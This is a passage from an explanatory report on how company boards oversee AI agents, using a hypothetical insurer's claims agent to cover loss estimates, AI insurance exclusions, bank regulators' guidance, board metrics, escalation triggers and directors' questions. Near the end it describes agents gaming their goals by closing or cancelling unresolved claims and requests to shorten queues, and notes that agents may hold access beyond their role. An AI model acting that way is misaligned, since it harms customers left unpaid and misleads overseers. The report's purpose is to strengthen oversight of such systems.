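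Many decisions don't need a precise probability. Suppose monitoring that detects the fault within three hours costs £150,000 a year and saves £5.75 million each time the fault occurs. It pays for itself if the fault happens more than about once in 38 years. Managers who disagree over whether the fault happens every five years or every twenty can still agree to buy the monitoring.

A payment cap limits how much an agent can misspend, even if no one has estimated the probability of a fault. If an enforced cap is £3 million a day and a fault lasts no more than three days, the agent cannot misspend more than £9 million. Without the cap, the same fault could cost £30 million if the agent paid every claimant the £1,000 maximum. But the cap does not limit fines, redress, or damage the agent could do through other systems it can reach.

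### What insurance covers

Companies usually absorb losses they can predict and insure against those they could not easily afford. The company that runs the claims agent would therefore budget for the £730,000 and look for cover against the £6 million. (Insurers buy policies against their own mistakes, as other companies do.)

Until recently, an insurance policy that did not mention AI might still pay for a loss that AI caused, because nothing in it excluded the loss. The insurance trade calls this "silent" cover. A think-tank has warned brokers that silent wording could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

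Some insurers now exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three exclusions for generative AI. They apply to commercial general liability policies, which cover injury to other people and damage to their property. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* sets out what each removes:

| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
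|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from finished products and completed work |

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for these policies in 49 US states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing lets an insurer use the exclusion, so the number doesn't show how many companies have lost cover.

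These forms would hardly affect the claims agent's £6 million, because a general liability policy would not normally repay a company for money it paid out by mistake. Policies for professional errors, cyber incidents and crime matter more, as does directors' and officers' insurance if shareholders sue. *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to several of these. Berkley, an American insurer, has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's actual or alleged use of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. The same article notes that an exclusion broad enough to include predictive text may be ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warns that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026,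 *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has a commercial interest in narrower exclusions, because brokers earn money by arranging cover.

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re offers one for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That would easily cover the claims agent's worst scenario, but it is far too little for the largest AI developers, which insurers say could face liabilities of tens of billions of dollars. Underwriters often set the terms by simulating how often the system makes errors, so a company might learn more about its agent's error rate by applying, even if it decided not to buy.

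Bloomberg Law reports that some of these policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain. The claims agent could immediately lose cover under the first kind if its supplier updated the model, and an agent built on a language model might never qualify for the second. The board should ask management to raise the £6 million fault with the company's broker and get a written answer on which policy would pay, how much, and what would void the cover.

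### US bank guidance on model risk

American bank regulators have published guidance since 2011 on model risk, the potential for losses when a bank bases decisions on a model's output. The Federal Reserve issued the current version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), in April with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to a footnote, such systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", and it leaves each bank to govern them itself.

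The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules and has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. That would probably have excluded Knight's order router, and the footnote excludes agents built on language models. Software like Zillow's, which forecasts prices statistically, would count as a model if a bank used it. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act on unsafe practices.

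The regulators also make a recommendation that still applies well to agents: assess risk across all of a bank's models together, because shared assumptions, data or methods could make several fail at once. A bank that runs its payment agent and its fraud checks on one rented model is exposed to this risk.

In November the OCC, which supervises national banks, published a separate framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the term the Trump administration now uses for AI in general. The framework covers agents but creates no new requirements, and banks need not set a separate risk appetite for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover both average performance and "low-frequency events that could cause material harm", which is the distinction between expected and tail loss.

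The OCC judges risk more by a system's consequences than by its sophistication. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), it suggests that a simple rules-based agent able to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the framework's four illustrative tiers of use, the highest of which covers partly or fully autonomous systems with a high financial or consumer impact. At a bank, the claims agent would probably belong in that tier, because its small payments add up to £2 million a day.

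The OCC was the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI, so banks supervised by the other two regulators have less to go on. But in October, sources told Reuters that all three were questioning banks about the limits on their agents, how staff monitor and approve the agents' actions, and how to shut autonomous systems down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). A bank that had calculated how much its payment agent could lose in three hours, and in three days, would have much of the answer ready.

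## What goes into a board report, and when news cannot wait

A company can work out how much its AI agent might lose in three days, but its directors may never see the figure. Directors mostly learn about AI agents from papers that management writes a few times a year, and many directors think poorly of those papers.

### What boards receive now

In April, APRA (2026) wrote to every company it supervises after examining how selected large banks, insurers and pension funds used AI. It found that their boards were keen on the benefits, but many directors did not yet know enough about the technology to challenge management on its risks. The boards relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations and summaries, and did not look closely enough at problems such as unpredictable model behaviour and the effect on critical operations. A supplier could tell the insurer's directors how accurate its model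 is on average, but it would not know that the claims agent signs in through an account that allows payments of £50,000.

APRA also found that companies tested AI on samples at a single point in time, although models can change and deteriorate, and few monitored them continuously. APRA's letter doesn't include the number of companies with each weakness, and APRA chose whom to examine, so its findings don't show how common these weaknesses are. But APRA has nothing to sell, unlike the sponsors of most surveys on the subject.

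PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covered about 600 directors of listed American companies, 71% of whom said their boards needed stronger AI skills. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports from the same survey that only 18% gave a rating of good or excellent to the measures they received linking AI's results and risks to business performance. OKDiario's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA* puts the figure for information on AI strategy at 46%. Directors therefore seem better informed about their companies' plans for AI than about the results. PwC sells advice and assurance on AI, so it benefits when directors feel underinformed.

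Executives are less worried. Only 10% thought a lack of the right information hampered their board's decisions, in a survey by PwC and The Conference Board, a business research group, that the Society for Corporate Governance (2026) summarises. That question covered all board business, not only AI, so the findings of the two surveys could both be accurate. Meanwhile, the share of large listed American companies that disclose AI to investors as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026).

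*AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East by IBM, which sells AI governance software. Eight in ten said an AI incident had reached their board or top management in the past year, and only 40% of those organisations cited a change to their AI governance policy in response. The question combined the board with top management, so the survey does not show how many of these incidents directors heard about. Only 37% had a board-reviewed figure for the financial risk created by gaps in their AI governance.

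### One page for the claims agent

PwC's guide offers 13 sample measures for a board report. Most track progress with AI, such as the share of staff who use approved tools daily. The four that concern risk include the percentage of high-risk systems that have passed validation and the number of significant incidents that managers escalated. The 13 measures would help a board follow a company's AI programme, but none shows how long a fault lasted or how many customers it hurt.

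Suppose the insurer has stopped confirming every small payment and instead rechecks a random 200 claims each working day. In September the weekend fault from the resilience example occurs, in which a handler notices on Monday what a supplier's update did on Friday evening. It makes the claims agent deduct the excess (the first part of a loss, which the customer bears) twice on one claim in twenty, and 1,500 customers each receive £100 too little. The page that reaches the board in October could look like this:

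| Line | April to June | July to September | Board's limit or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in use, and share on the inventory | 11 (100%) | 17 (82%) | 100% |
| Authority changed since the board last approved it | No change | Agent now also settles bicycle claims; the head of claims approved this | Board approves if the possible daily payout doubles or human checks end |
| Tolerances and harm limits breached | None | Two, from one fault: accuracy and customers harmed | None |
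| Near misses | 3 (none caught by luck) | 9 (3 caught by luck) | None set |
| Worst fault: time to notice, then to stop | No fault found | 66 hours, then 6 hours | 48 hours in all |
| Planted errors caught | 570 of 600 (95%) | 510 of 600 (85%) | 90% |
| Customers harmed | None found | 1,500 underpaid, of whom 1,320 repaid; 12 went without something essential | 1,000 from one fault; 20 without something essential |
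| Largest plausible loss | £1.25 million | £9 million | No more than a 5% chance of losing over £5 million in a year |
| Model and supplier changes | 1, tested first | 4, one untested; 7 of 12 control tests predate the latest | All tested first |

The share of the insurer's agents listed in its inventory fell between spring and summer, but the summer count was the first proper check. In the spring, the technology department counted only the agents already on its list, so the share was certain to be 100%. In the summer, it searched for active passwords and access tokens and found 17 agents, three of which were not on the list. That search would still miss agents inside a supplier's software or at the repair firms that send in invoices. Many companies have no such list. *As AI agents evolve*, a Gulf News opinion piece by a writer linked to the survey's sponsor, reports that only 34% of more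 than 800 leaders in risk, compliance and technology said their organisations kept a formal inventory of AI models. IBM (2026) found that 70% of 2,000 technology executives thought teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track.

The authority line guards against authority creep, but it can mislead if management fills it in from the delegation schedule instead of from what the agent's account allows. The line should therefore also give the date an engineer last tried to exceed the limit.

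The number of breaches means little without the size and duration of each one. In September, accuracy was about 95% for three days, when the limit allowed at most two days below 97%. The count would still have been one if the fault had lasted three weeks. Counts of zero might only mean that the limits are too loose or that nobody measures against them.

A near miss is a mistake caught before it affects a customer. Nine in a quarter may mean that the agent is getting worse, or that staff have become more willing to report. An unusually low number should worry directors more. Organisations in IBM's survey averaged 54 AI agent incidents last year, according to IT-Online, or about one a week, though companies probably define an incident differently. Directors learn more from how each near miss was caught. A control has worked if the payment system blocks a £4,000 payment, but if a handler happens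 to recognise a neighbour's name on a letter, the insurer has been lucky and the next such mistake may get through.

The reported time to notice a fault depends on when the clock starts. It should start at the first wrong payment, which the payment system can date exactly. If managers started it when somebody opened an incident record on Monday, they would report six hours instead of 72, and the insurer would appear to have met its target. The figure also covers only faults that somebody has found, so a fault that has run unnoticed since June would not appear in it.

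Reviewers caught 85% of planted errors this quarter, down from 95%, and with 600 planted each time, the fall is far too large to be chance. The reviewers may be tired, or the people who plant the errors may have made them subtler. The page should therefore include any change in difficulty, since that would make the two percentages not comparable.

The insurer has identified 1,500 underpaid customers, but there may be others. Suppose that reviewers also found 11 unrelated underpayments among the 13,000 claims they rechecked during the quarter. The agent settled 920,000 claims, so that rate implies about 780 underpaid customers, or about 920 after allowing for the 15% of errors that reviewers miss. Because the estimate rests on only 11 cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 450 to 1,650, and the insurer has paid only the 11 that reviewers found. If the board saw only the figure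 for the 1,500 identified customers, it might think the problem was nearly over once they had all been paid.

The largest plausible loss rose from £1.25 million to £9 million, although the agent's spending powers did not change. In June, managers assumed that they would notice criminals diverting the agent's payments within three hours. After September, they had to use the three days it had actually taken to notice and stop a fault, which gives £9 million at the daily limit of £3 million. On that basis, the earlier scenario analysis gives about a 12% chance of losing more than £5 million in a year, which is outside the insurer's risk appetite. The June figure was already wrong, and the board could have found this out by asking for the evidence behind the three hours.

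The last line helps directors spot good results that apply only to an older version of the system. All 12 of the insurer's control tests passed, so a page with coloured ratings would show 12 green marks. But seven of those tests took place before the supplier's latest update, so only five describe the agent that is paying claims today. The Gulf News article argues that an outdated pass can be more dangerous than a failed test, because people investigate failures and move on from passes. It suggests that boards ask for the date of each result, the version it covers and what has changed since.

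Suppliers may not announce every change, so the insurer can run the same few hundred old claims through a copy of the agent every morning, including weekends. A language model's answers may vary slightly from day to day, but a sudden jump in the number of changed decisions would suggest that the model had changed. With an automatic alarm, this test could have revealed the double deduction on Saturday. It would also answer part of APRA's objection to testing by sample, which is strongest when a company takes one sample and relies on it for a year.

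### Triggers between meetings

The October page reaches directors weeks after the fault. For news that cannot wait, the board needs escalation triggers, which are measured events or levels that oblige management to tell a named person, committee or board within a set time. APRA expects the AI strategies that boards oversee to include clearly defined triggers, aligned with the company's resilience objectives. The insurer's might be:

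| What happens | Who must know | Within |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more wrong claims in the daily sample of 200 | Head of claims | 1 hour |
| Seven or more wrong claims in the sample, or anyone stops the agent | Chief executive and chief risk officer | 2 hours |
| One fault may have harmed 500 customers, or left ten without something essential | Chair of the risk committee | 4 hours |
| The insurer expects to exceed an impact tolerance, or the agent gets past an enforced limit | Whole board | 24 hours |

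Management can calculate how often a trigger will go off by accident. If the agent gets 1% of claims wrong, the most that the insurer's risk appetite allows, a daily sample of 200 contains two mistakes on average. By chance, it will contain four or more on about one day in seven, and seven or more on about one working day a year. If a fault affects 5% of claims, the sample will almost always contain at least four mistakes, and will contain at least seven on about seven days in eight. The lower trigger of four mistakes therefore suits the head of claims, who can look into a false alarm in an hour, better than the chief executive, who would soon stop reading alerts if a false one arrived every week or two.

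The committee chair is told when 500 customers may have been harmed, which is half the board's limit and leaves time to act before the insurer reaches it. The trigger doesn't require confirmed harm because in September the managers argued for four hours over whether the fault was real, and they could have delayed the report by arguing longer. The four-hour deadline for telling the chair should start when the handler first suspects a fault. The chair would then have heard on Monday afternoon, while the agent was still underpaying people.

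The double deduction had harmed 500 customers by Saturday evening, but no trigger would have gone off that weekend because the insurer wasn't taking samples. Triggers depend on monitoring, so a weekend reviewer would have helped these customers more than a shorter deadline.

Somebody also has to act on the message, as nobody did on Knight Capital's 97 warning emails. Each recipient therefore needs a deputy, and if neither acknowledges the message within a set time, it should go to the next level up. The system that measures the sample should send the alerts itself, so that the head of claims does not have to decide whether to report her own agent. Regulators' deadlines can be tighter than the board's. An Australian insurer would have to notify APRA of a disruption outside tolerance within 24 hours, so its directors should hear before then.

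OKDiario reports that 44% of the directors in PwC's survey had, in the past year, clarified the procedures for bringing significant cyber incidents to them. A double deduction would not trigger those procedures, because nobody attacked the insurer and no data leaked. In Gibson's article, 32% of executives expected that managing more autonomous agents by 2027 would require defined thresholds for escalating to a person.

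When the call comes, the chair of the risk committee can confirm that a named manager has the power to stop the agent, that handlers are paying customers in hardship, and that the company has told its regulators. Directors should not diagnose the model or choose which claims to pay first. The minutes should record when the chair got the call.

### Which committee takes what

PwC divides oversight of AI among the usual committees of American boards. The audit committee handles AI risks and model governance, the compensation committee handles the effect on staff and incentives, and the nominating committee handles directors' skills and communication with investors. The whole board remains responsible for strategy. Only 17% of boards in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, have a technology committee, up from 15% in 2021. Gibson reports that 26% of the executives in IBM's survey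 said their boards had an AI committee.

EY's *How boards can lead in a world remade by AI* notes that most S&P 500 companies have added AI to an existing committee's remit, usually the audit committee's. It warns that giving AI to one committee can isolate the subject, and recommends writing each committee's share of the work into its terms of reference. A technology committee would probably treat the double deduction as a software defect and overlook the 12 customers who went without something essential.

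The insurer has a separate risk committee, which makes a cleaner division possible:

| Who | What they take |
|---|---|
| Whole board | Changes of authority that need its approval, breaches, and the largest plausible loss against its risk appetite |
| Risk committee | The full page every quarter, and the calls between meetings |
| Audit committee | Whether the figures are right, and the yearly declaration on controls |
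| Remuneration committee | Whether bonuses reward fast decisions over correct ones |
| Nomination committee | Whether enough directors can follow the page |

The risk committee asks how well the company is controlling the agent, and the audit committee asks what evidence supports the answer. One committee can do both jobs, but after a quarter spent discussing an 85% catch rate, its members may forget to ask who measured it. The insurer also needs a rule for faults that concern every committee, as September's did. The simplest rule is for the risk committee to lead and its chair to report to the whole board.

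In IBM's survey, 98% of executives said their organisations had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. They agreed much less about who answers for an agent's mistakes. The most common choice, the head of information or technology, was chosen by only 17%. At the insurer, the head of claims answers for them, and she should present the page herself, with the technology director there to explain the supplier's update.

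It is less clear how often boards should discuss the subject. *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) reports a survey of 772 directors and executives by Protiviti and BoardProspects. Of the organisations that said they had high returns on AI, 63% discussed it at every board meeting, compared with 13% of those with low returns. Protiviti infers that regular oversight contributes to better results, but it is at least as likely that boards spend more time on AI when it is earning money. The survey also measured returns rather than harm, so it gives no reason to discuss the claims agent at every meeting. A one-page quarterly report, with triggers for earlier reporting, is probably enough for an agent that is working as expected.

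### Who checks the figures

Nearly every figure in the board report comes from the people whose work it measures. The head of claims owns the agent, and her reputation depends on it. She can make it look better without lying, by choosing when timing starts or how subtle the planted errors are. At Star, the Australian casino company, the executives who failed in their duties were those who did not pass bad news up.

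When an AI agent's work must be right every time, PwC advises passing it through a control the agent cannot influence, according to Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026). Boards can likewise ask for reports with figures that the person reporting them cannot influence.

| Line | Weak source | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | Questionnaire to department heads | Security team's search for active credentials |
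| Time to notice | Claims department's incident log | Payment system's record of the first wrong payment |
| Planted errors caught | Claims department plants and counts them | Risk function plants them; payment system counts |
| Customers harmed | Complaints | Random claims that people outside the department recheck |
| Model changes | Supplier's notices | The same old claims, rerun every morning |

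Internal audit is well placed to check these sources because it answers to the board. It could recalculate three of the nine lines each quarter without announcing which, and would cover all nine within nine months if it never repeated a line. APRA found that many internal audit and risk functions lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents, and that their work often lagged behind deployment. An auditor who cannot interpret the agent's logs can still compare the page with the payment system's records. For checks that need more expertise, the insurer may have to hire outside specialists to work under the auditor's direction.

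Agents can do some of the checking, as the Gulf News article proposes, because fixed rules cannot interpret a changed instruction or a policy written in plain language. The article adds that such an agent's work must be traceable and open to challenge, with a person accountable for the conclusion. The checking agent should also run on a different model from the claims agent.

Outside assurance means paying an independent firm to test a system and give an opinion. PwC thinks it may be appropriate for the highest-risk models, though it mentions internal audit as an alternative and has a business in AI assurance. Companies seldom require it from suppliers. In the IBM survey that Gibson describes, 13% required independent assurance or certification for third-party AI, and 21% monitored the risk continuously. An opinion covers the questions the company paid to have answered, as of the date of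 the test. A favourable opinion from June would have described the agent as it was before the update that caused the underpayments. The insurer would get more for its money by asking the firm to attempt things that management says are impossible, such as making a payment of £1,001 or creating a new login for an agent that somebody has just switched off.

### The declaration on material controls

British listed companies have another reason to get these figures right, because their boards must make the material controls declaration in Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code. PwC's *Provision 29, "material controls declaration"* explains that the declaration describes controls at the balance sheet date, and that boards must also give its basis and disclose any ineffective control they have not yet fixed. The Code applies on a "comply or explain" basis, according to Slaughter and May's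 *UK Corporate Governance reform*. Companies with a December year end will make their first declaration in early 2027.

The FRC has since tried to reassure companies that there is no correct number of material controls, that they need not publish a list of them, and that the Code does not expressly require external assurance (Swabey, 2026, *Technical Briefing August 2026*). An article by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, describes a trial disclosure by the water company United Utilities, which covered 13 principal risks, their controls and the assurance over them in two pages. Doug Webb, an audit committee chair, said the FRC's feedback was that this "felt about right". The article also notes that American law on financial reporting defines the weaknesses a company must declare, but companies applying Provision 29 have no equivalent definition.

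The insurer's board would have to decide whether controls on the claims agent are material. Since the agent pays out £2 million a day, the payment limits and the daily recheck of claims probably are. Because the declaration covers a single date, it can omit earlier failures. If the insurer starts weekend rechecks in November, its board can truthfully declare the control effective on 31 December, and shareholders might never read that it failed for three days in September. If the supplier updates the model on 20 December, the board's declaration will be based on tests of an older version.

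Boards can reduce the second problem by relying on ongoing monitoring as well as a year-end test. EY reviewed more than 100 annual reports by companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies. It says boards should be able to show how ongoing monitoring and the year-end review together support their conclusion. The insurer could rerun its 12 control tests after every update, so the board would have a current result at year-end.

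### More data or a shorter page

A nine-line page leaves out nearly everything the insurer knows about its agent, and some directors will want more. They have some reason to, because management writes the summary and chooses what to leave out, and a director who reads only summaries may never learn what to ask.

The usual alternative is a long pack that directors do not finish. Gearing-Bell cites research on 1,676 organisations in which the average board pack was 220 pages in 2025, up 27% since 2019. Undated research by Board Intelligence found that directors spend just under four hours on a pack and can read at most 30 pages an hour with understanding, so they would get through about 120 of the 220 pages. Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* reports that half of organisations said directors had complained in the past two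 years that papers were too long, and 43% that they were too detailed.

Board Intelligence, which sells software and advice for writing board papers, took part in all this research except perhaps the page count. The Chartered Governance Institute's new guidance, *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), also has a Board Intelligence employee as its principal author. But company secretaries, who have less to gain, also think the quality of information matters. In the Institute's *Our annual Boardroom Bellwether report* (2026), a survey of more than 300 governance professionals, 58% named it as a key influence on a board's scrutiny.

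A live screen of the agent's results would let directors see them without management choosing what to show. But it would also tempt directors to manage the agent themselves, and it could make their legal position worse, because a court might ask why nobody on the board noticed a figure that was on the screen for three days.

The insurer can keep the page short by moving the detail behind each line to an appendix. Only agents that could do serious harm, such as the claims agent and the coding agent, need a page of their own, and the other 15 can share one. Management should need the audit committee's agreement to drop or redefine a line, and when a definition changes, the page should show the figure under both definitions for a quarter. Under that rule, the October page would have shown 100% of agents on the inventory by the old method and 82% by the new one.

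## Questions directors ask, and how to judge the answers

Directors who have read the insurer's October page still have to question the managers who wrote it. Directors' institutes, accountancy firms and law firms publish lists of questions they can use. Most of these lists are free, though most of the publishers also sell other products or services.

### Published question lists

KPMG offers boards 13 questions about agents. *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026), from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), has four sets of four questions about AI in general, each with four "red flags". Touhill's *Discussion Guide for Board Decisions on AI* (2026) lists 25 questions for a cyber-risk handbook from America's National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) and the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group. MinterEllison's questions are part of a longer guide that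 covers agents in more detail than the other three.

| List | Questions about agents | Missing from the questions | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | What AI systems may decide, who is responsible, how to shut them down | Spending, recent changes to powers, customers already harmed | Audit and advice |
| AICD | Which controls manage agents' risks | Spending, stopping an agent, customers already harmed | Courses for directors |
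| Touhill | Whether agents can reach only the data they should | Spending, authority, customers already harmed | Membership and training (NACD) |
| MinterEllison | What agents must never do, how to classify them, whether the company can stop them at once | Total spending, who last changed an agent's powers, customers already harmed | Legal advice |

All four cover suppliers, regulation and whether people in the company know enough about AI, but none includes a question about how much an agent could spend in a day.

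The questions' wording is a bigger weakness than the gaps. A manager could answer 13 of the AICD's 16 questions with a plain yes, including "Does our risk management framework adequately address our AI-related risks?" The insurer's managers could have said yes to that in good faith on the Friday when the double deduction began. The Institute of Directors' *AI Governance in the Boardroom*, for British boards, includes many similar questions, such as whether the company has an AI policy. It draws on 12 principles by the consultant Pauline Norstrom, who also sits on the group that produced it. Touhill does better in places by adding "How do we know?" and asking how the company tests its defences.

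Publishers have a reason to prefer questions about policies and frameworks, because a company that lacks one can buy help with it. A consultancy can't tell directors when the insurer last stopped its own agent. The commercial connection is sometimes explicit. Pellet's *The 2026 AI Board Playbook* reports a survey run with Diligent, which sells software to boards, and carries a consultancy's "Seven AI Strategy Questions" as sponsored content.

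Red flags are more useful than questions alone, because a new director may not recognise a bad answer, but they need careful interpretation. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025) counts the discovery of unknown AI tools as a red flag. But the insurer found three unlisted agents last summer because it had finally searched properly, and a board that treated the discovery as a failure would discourage the next search. In the NACD survey the paper cites, only 21% of boards said they had done an audit to find where their companies used AI.

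### Eight questions about agents

Each question below needs a name, date, amount or event as its answer, so a general assurance is not enough. The insurer's managers might reply as follows at a risk committee meeting in late October.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer | Document to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents can spend money or bind us? | "Only the claims agent, and our AI policy covers it." | "Eight of 17. Five can pay, and three can make promises to customers or suppliers. Each has a named owner." | The payment system's list of accounts that can pay, beside the inventory of agents |
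| Who widened an agent's powers last? | "All changes go through change control." | "The head of claims, on 14 July. She added bicycle claims and left the daily limit alone." | Log of permission changes since the board's last approval |
| What is the most one could do in a day? | "It can't pay more than £1,000 a claim." | "Pay out £3 million. An engineer tried to go over that last week, and the payment system refused." | Result of the engineer's test |
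| When did we last stop one, and what happened? | "We can switch it off at any time." | "On 8 October. Most payments stopped in nine minutes, but bicycle claims ran for another hour on a separate account, which we have closed." | Payment records for the two hours after the stop |
| How would we learn that it was wrong? | "Accuracy is 99%." | "Of the last ten faults, our checks caught six, customers four." | List of those faults, with who noticed each and when |
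| Who has been harmed? | "Complaints are steady." | "We underpaid 1,500 people in September and have repaid 1,320. We think about 900 others went undetected over the summer." | Repayment list, and one badly affected customer's full file |
| What happens if the supplier changes the model? | "The contract requires them to tell us." | "Our morning test would show it. The agent then pays only claims under £100 until it passes the full tests." | Date of each update, beside the date the insurer noticed it |
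| Which decisions will we never delegate? | "A human is always involved in the important ones." | "Refusals and hardship cases. The claims system rejects both if they come from an agent." | The board's list, with the test that shows the software enforces it |

**Which AI agents can spend money or bind the company?** This question tests whether managers know what their systems can do, or only what the policy allows. An agent can commit a company without paying anyone. For example, a helpline agent might promise to reimburse a customer's hotel bill, or a purchasing agent might accept a supplier's terms. MinterEllison gives the example of an agent that books travel and may also have the technical access to approve expenses or reassign budgets. Suppliers can also add agents to software the company already uses by switching on a feature. Directors should therefore ask whether managers built the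 list of agents from working accounts or from what departments reported.

**Widened powers.** The word "last" in the question means a manager has to describe something that happened. If the reply is that nobody has changed anything, the director can ask who checked. A permissions log may not show an increase in risk, because the same powers can become riskier when an agent's surroundings change. MinterEllison advises reassessing an agent whenever its autonomy, scope or operating environment changes materially. If the insurer began accepting invoices directly from repair firms' own agents, its claims agent would have the same permissions, but outsiders would have a new way to mislead it.

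**What is the most the agent could spend or damage in a day?** Managers often answer with the limit on a single action or with an average. Even a correct total may depend on when the day starts. The claims agent handles about 417 claims an hour, so if a fault made it pay £1,000 on each one from five in the afternoon, it would spend nearly £3 million by midnight. If the daily limit reset at midnight, it could spend another £3 million by about seven the next morning. A limit that covers any 24 hours prevents this. For agents that do not make payments, the director should ask about other kinds of damage, such as how many customer records the coding agent could delete and how long the insurer would need to restore them.

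Betsy Atkins' *Questions Boards Should Ask Management on Agentic AI*, a short list on a company director's website, includes the question of where the "kill switch" is. Management can answer by naming a button that nobody has pressed. If the director asks when it was last used, the answer should be a date, and an honest one will usually include something that went wrong. MinterEllison adds that people should be able to stop an agent without specialised technical knowledge. If the date is 8 October, for example, the director could ask who pressed the button and whether the duty manager on a Sunday night could have done it.

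"No material incidents" may be true by the company's own definition even if customers were harmed. Directors should therefore ask who was harmed, rather than whether anyone was, so that the manager has to explain how the insurer looked for harm. A director should also read one complete file from the claim to the repayment, perhaps that of a customer who went without heating. She may find three letters that contradict each other, which no total would show. An organisation can also consult the people it serves. At Canteen, an Australian charity for young people affected by cancer, the committee that set the rules on AI regularly consulted staff and the young people the charity serves, according to the AICD.

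**A changed model.** A contractual duty to give notice of model changes is worth having, as MinterEllison recommends, but the answer should also cover what the insurer does if it gets no notice. It should name the person who decides whether the agent keeps making payments while engineers test the new version. Otherwise whoever is in the office will decide, and the easiest choice is to let the agent continue.

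### A follow-up that changes the answer

At the same meeting, a director asks the head of claims how she would find out that the agent was wrong. She replies that reviewers recheck 200 random claims every working day and found 99% of last week's sample correct. The committee is ready to move on.

"Random from which claims?" the director asks.

The head of claims says the rechecked claims were drawn from all those the agent settled. The director asks what happens to the claims it doesn't settle. The head of claims replies that handlers take refusals, hardship cases and anything above £1,000. The technology director adds that the agent closes a claim if the customer doesn't send a photograph within 14 days of the agent's request. Nobody in the room knows how many claims it closes this way, or whether anyone has ever rechecked one.

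The figures arrive nine days later. The agent closes about 200 claims a day. Reviewers rechecked 100 of them and found that in 30 the customer had already sent enough evidence for the insurer to pay. That implies about 60 people a day wrongly go unpaid, though the sample is small and the true number could be anywhere from 40 to 80. At 60 a day, it would take 17 days to reach the board's limit of 1,000 customers harmed by one fault. The 99% figure was accurate but covered only claims that ended in a payment.

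MinterEllison describes a similar failure, in which an agent told to reduce customers' waiting times starts cancelling unresolved requests instead of passing them to staff. The claims agent is meant to settle claims promptly, and closing a claim removes it from the queue just as paying it does.

The episode also shows that the board's list of decisions it will never delegate has to cover outcomes as well as named actions. The board had kept refusals for people, but a customer whose claim the agent closes gets nothing, just as she would after a refusal. MinterEllison suggests "bright lines" for decisions with significant legal consequences, actions that affect vulnerable people, and irreversible or high-value transactions. The insurer could draw one by outcome, so that software alone never decides that a customer gets nothing. Engineers can block a particular command, such as "refuse", more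 easily than they can enforce that rule, so the insurer also needs a list of every command that can leave a customer with nothing. Somebody has to update that list whenever the agent gets a new tool.

### Whether boards need an AI specialist

The director who asked about the sample did not need to know anything about language models, but technical answers are harder to judge. Suppose she asks what prevents the agent from paying £1,001 and hears that the limit is "built in". That could mean only that somebody wrote the limit into the agent's instructions, and a director who does not know how that differs from a limit the agent cannot exceed will probably accept the answer.

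Some commentators want a specialist on the board for this reason. The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* contrasts their view with that of the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which thinks the right arrangement varies by company. The most often quoted evidence for expertise is a study by Weill, Woerner and Banner of MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), which covered 2,788 listed American companies with revenues above $1 billion. The researchers used software to search the biographies of the companies' 28,779 directors for keywords about newer technologies, including AI, and interviewed 12 directors. They classed a board as "digitally and AI savvy" if it had at least three directors whose biographies matched, which 26% did. Those companies' return on equity, or profit as a percentage of shareholders' funds, averaged 10.9 percentage points above their industry's, while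 the other companies averaged 3.8 points below.

The gap is large, but it is weak evidence that adding a specialist improves oversight:

- Profitable companies may find it easier to attract such directors, and companies that already do well with AI may be more likely to mention it in directors' biographies.
- The study counts boards with three or more savvy directors, so it offers no support for appointing one.
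- CFI.co's *Boards and AI* (2026) points out that the figure measures who sits on the board and not how the board works.
- Return on equity does not measure harm. An insurer whose agent wrongly refused valid claims would report a slightly higher return.

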